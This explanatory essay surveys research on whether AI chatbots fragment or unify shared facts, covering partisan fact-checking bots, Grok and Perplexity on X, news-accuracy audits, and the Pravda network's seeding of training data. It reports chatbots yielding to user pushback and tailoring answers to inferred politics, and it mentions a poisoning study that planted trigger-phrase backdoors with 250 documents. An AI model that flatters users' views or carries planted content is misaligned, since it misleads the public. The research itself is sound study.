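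Factual answers can shift as well as political stances. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) describes research in which users' personal attributes influenced responses even on tasks with an objectively correct answer. Euronews' *Can we trust AI to guide climate policy?* (2026) reports that chatbots gave way on climate questions when users pushed back.

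AI answers can also differ in what they include and emphasize without disagreeing on the facts. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) examined how ChatGPT responds to users whose politics it has inferred from earlier sessions. The reasoning and vocabulary varied even when the answers covered the same topics. Two people could therefore receive only true statements and still form different impressions of an issue, much as in paltering.

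Chance also produces some differences in chatbots' answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, repeatedly put the same questions about Russian disinformation to four chatbots. Three of them changed their position on a false claim in only 3–4% of comparisons, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 17%. Any study of personalisation has to subtract this background variation before attributing differences to the user's identity.

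### Chatbots with a political slant

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They told one to reflect left-leaning principles and let it search only left-leaning outlets, such as The Guardian and MSNBC. The other had right-leaning instructions and searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both also had to cite a fact-checking organisation where possible.

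When 293 Americans could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, most liberals (88.8%) and a smaller majority of conservatives (64.2%) chose the one that matched their politics.

The two chatbots nevertheless gave mostly the same verdicts. The left-leaning one correctly labelled 88–91% of true headlines and 90–91% of false ones, and the right-leaning one 80–86% and 85–91%. At the lowest of these rates, both would still have correctly labelled about 68% of the true headlines and 75% of the false ones, even if they never made a mistake on the same headline. He and colleagues also found that each chatbot's verdict on a headline hardly varied from user to user.

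The requirement to cite fact-checkers probably explains much of this agreement, and a party that built its own chatbot could drop that requirement. Chatbots can therefore be slanted in tone and sources and still agree on the facts, but the experiment does not show how far they would disagree if a developer wanted them to.

A similar division has appeared on X, where users can ask the accounts of two AI services, Grok and Perplexity, whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, found that people who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. On posts that both services rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time and flatly contradicted each other 13.6% of the time. They differed more mildly on the remaining posts, about a third of the total.

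Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, found closer agreement between Grok and a Perplexity model, which confirmed 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. The comparison included only posts on which both models reached a clear verdict, which excludes many of the hard cases.

Some of the disagreement comes from the posts rather than from politics. Wack and Warren report that three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts in a later version of Renault and colleagues' study. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, and Grok agreed with them 57.9% of the time.

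### The case that AI brings people together

The opposite argument is that AI can bring people's views of the world closer together, because only a few chatbots are popular. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews distinguishes between technologies that bring those views closer and technologies that push them apart. Social media pushes them apart by giving each user a different feed. The philosopher Dan Williams builds on Matthews in an essay summarised by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. He argues that language models bring views closer by moving the information people receive back towards evidence and expertise. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* likewise suggests that a handful of AI systems are rebuilding the shared reality that earlier technologies broke up.

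Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, tested the idea with tens of thousands of survey responses on policies and political beliefs. All the chatbots tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions, though to different degrees. A critique in UnHerd (2026) called the analysis questionable at best by social science standards. The result is also weak evidence about whether people agree on facts, because moderate opinions can be inaccurate, and two people can both become more moderate while still disputing what happened.

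Chatbots tend to give similar answers about well-known conspiracy theories. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) found that the older chatbots it tested generally identified conspiracy theories as such and countered them with factual statements. The main exception was Grok, especially in a "Fun Mode" that answered with jokes. A company can therefore reduce this similarity with a product setting.

Models also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Overlapping training data, similar methods of further training and similar designs could all contribute.

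*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Asking several chatbots is therefore a much weaker check than asking several independent witnesses.

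These figures do not show that models agree more than they should. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that judging this requires a baseline for how often independent models would agree. Models and people alike make the same errors on hard questions, so a test full of hard questions will make models look more alike. But even unsurprising agreement has the effect that Alder illustrates, because people who rely on similar models will share those models' errors and have fewer neighbours who know better.

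So far, too few people use chatbots for news to produce that effect across a whole public. In 2026, 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's annual *Digital News Report* used them for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). If a tenth of each camp in Birch consulted and believed a perfectly accurate chatbot, agreement between the camps would rise only from 40% to 46%.

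On X, chatbots answer publicly, so one request can inform other readers. In a later count cited by Wack and Warren, Renault and colleagues found 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests between February and September 2025. But Bobek and colleagues analysed 169,137 exchanges for *Asking Grok* (2026) and found that Grok's replies often reached only small audiences.

### Whether people accept the verdict

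A shared source can bring two camps together only if both believe it. He and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, checked the headlines with a chatbot, and then rated them again. Everyone used two chatbots in the first experiment and chose one of them in the second.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
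|---|---|---|
| True headline, correct verdict | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, correct verdict | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts from the chatbot worked across party lines. They reduced trust in false headlines by the same amount whatever the chatbot's perceived politics. For true headlines that favoured the other party, correct verdicts raised trust somewhat less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant.

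People also followed the chatbot's verdicts when they were wrong. Calling a true headline false lowered people's trust in the headline about as much as calling it true raised it. The experiments had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of each change may come from thinking about a headline for longer or guessing what the researchers wanted, but neither explains why trust moved in opposite directions depending on the verdict.

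Partisanship can affect how people respond to a fact-check when they know which chatbot wrote it. In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier research. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Even an accurate chatbot can therefore become less useful as a shared source of facts because of who people think is behind it.

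Chatbots' fact-checks have become more accurate since the first such experiments. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna and colleagues showed ChatGPT's fact-checks to some of their 2,159 American participants. The checks did not necessarily help people tell true headlines from false ones. ChatGPT had labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true, according to He and colleagues, whose own chatbots could search the web and reached at least 80%.

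Chatbots can also confirm true claims, which older systems of correction rarely do. This matters because people also lose a common set of facts when they become sceptical of everything. Wack and Warren studied 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. Grok rated 51.4% of the posts that received a clear verdict as true. Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, displays notes only on posts that contributors consider misleading. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in this sample, and X displayed none of them.

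The 51.4% figure is based on Grok's own judgement, though, and its answers often gave users no way to check it. Only 30.4% of the answers named or linked a source, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

### How accurate chatbots are on news

Audits of chatbots give very different error rates, largely because they ask different kinds of questions and count different faults. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the broadest of these audits, covered ordinary news questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Serious problems with sources affected 31% of answers and major inaccuracies affected 20%, so the often-quoted 45% is not the share of answers that were false. Gemini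 did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

Other audits test chatbots with false claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January 2026 and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In mid-July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed that the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

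NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. An answer from Meta AI failed this standard because it attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and cast doubt on the story only in the sixth paragraph.

The chatbots also left false stories completely unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, even though a page of search results passed if it contained one relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both. Google fairly objected that the audit's queries are rare and unlike normal use. The audit measures how chatbots handle propaganda when someone asks about it, not how often users receive it.

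These rates cannot establish a trend because the claims, chatbots and scoring rules differ. Chatbots probably do worse on breaking news than any of these rates indicate. *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025) reports that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers during the June 2025 conflict, when reliable reports were still scarce.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models tried to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. The models struggled on their own but improved when researchers supplied selected evidence. A chatbot's accuracy therefore depends heavily on its sources, which gives propagandists a reason to publish material for chatbots to draw on.

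### How false material gets into an answer

A chatbot that searches the web can pick up false material from the pages it finds, and its developer can stop this by blocking those sites. False material can also enter through the training data. Blocking a site after training does not remove its influence on the model, and doing so may require expensive retraining.

The best-studied attempt to exploit both routes is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. The French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of them in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites investigations that counted over 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and concluded that its main aim was apparently to fill training data rather than to attract human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". The material can also reach language models indirectly through Wikipedia, a source for many of them,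 where CheckFirst's *Pravda Network* found it.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A monthly release of Common Crawl contains about two billion pages, so even 40,000 articles would make up only one page in 50,000. They could matter more on obscure subjects, where they might make up most of the training text.

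A page in Common Crawl's archive does not necessarily end up in a model. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times, and the model completed it almost word for word. But it could not do the same for text from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, perhaps because Meta had filtered them out. The model was also too old to have learned from most Pravda articles. Even when a model can complete an article from memory, this does not show that it would assert the article's claims in answer to a question.

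DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a large model. The models in that experiment were trained to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is a much simpler change than changing what they say about Ukraine.

States can influence models through the media they control, without hidden websites. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and traced such effects to state-controlled media in the training data. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete phrases from state media more often than older ones did. This is some of the clearest evidence that AI can give different publics different accounts,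 based on the language they use rather than personal tailoring.

### Deliberate seeding or missing sources

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in about a third of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues doubted that the cause was grooming, the planting of false content online for chatbots to pick up. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones, and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

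In their own test in April 2025, the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, producing 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), almost all from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four of those answers used the link to support a falsehood.

The network's sites appeared in 34 answers, 14 to NewsGuard's specific questions and 20 to questions that Alyukov and colleagues had matched to details found only in Pravda stories. If the network had changed the chatbots' general picture of the war, its sites should have appeared in answers to many other kinds of questions too. The researchers concluded that the sites appeared because of a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published little, so that a search returns whatever exists.

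The test used only 13 questions, all in English, so it could easily have missed successful seeding on other subjects. The two explanations are also compatible, as Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues. An operator can look for a subject that nobody else covers, or invent one, and publish hundreds of articles about it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. The network's size and design suggest that its operators intended to influence machines. Judging by the 416 answers, in early 2025 they mostly succeeded on subjects where they had no competition.

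Developers can block known propaganda sites, as the makers of TildeOpen did when they filtered the Pravda network out of their training data. But blocking a site leaves a gap in reliable reporting that the next site can fill. Adding reliable reporting closes that gap. NPR cites research by Wack and others in which fact-checking articles greatly improved models' answers once they were in the training data. Blocking has also been incomplete. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported in September that chatbots were still passing on material from outlets under EU sanctions.

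### How much people disagreed before

Partisans disputed plain facts long before generative models. Larry Bartels's *Beyond the Running Tally* (2002) showed that in 1988 a majority of strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under President Reagan, although it had fallen from over 13% to about 4%. In a 2018 Gallup poll, 89% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans said human activity was the main cause of global warming. If everyone else is counted as giving the opposite answer, a randomly chosen Democrat and Republican had a 38% chance of agreeing, compared with 80% for two Democrats and 55% for two Republicans. Chatbots could not have contributed to that gap, though social media and partisan news could have.

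Surveys can also exaggerate such gaps, because some people give the answer that makes their party look good. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues paid Americans small sums for correct answers and for admitting that they did not know, which sharply reduced the gap between the parties.

People still share some judgements about news. In a study by He and colleagues, liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly, before using a chatbot, in their trust in false headlines or in true ones from Reuters and the Associated Press. Conservatives trusted true headlines less than liberals did only when the headlines came from fact-checkers. The study used one sample of paid volunteers in one country and had no earlier round for comparison.

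The *Digital News Report* has tracked attitudes for longer, and its measure of overall trust in news fell to 37% in 2026, the lowest level since 2015, according to Advanced Television. This figure doesn't measure whether people agree on facts, since people who distrust the news may still believe the same facts, and people who trust it may disagree if they trust different newspapers.

No long-running survey appears to track whether different groups agree on the same set of facts, whether they are right, and whether they rely on the same sources. Nobody can therefore say whether people share more facts, fewer or about as many as they did in 2022. Researchers could start by repeating old survey questions, paying respondents for correct answers and updating the answer key as the facts change. To find out whether AI had caused a change, they would also need to give randomly chosen people from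 opposing groups access to a chatbot for news, then check whether those groups agreed more or less than similar groups without access.
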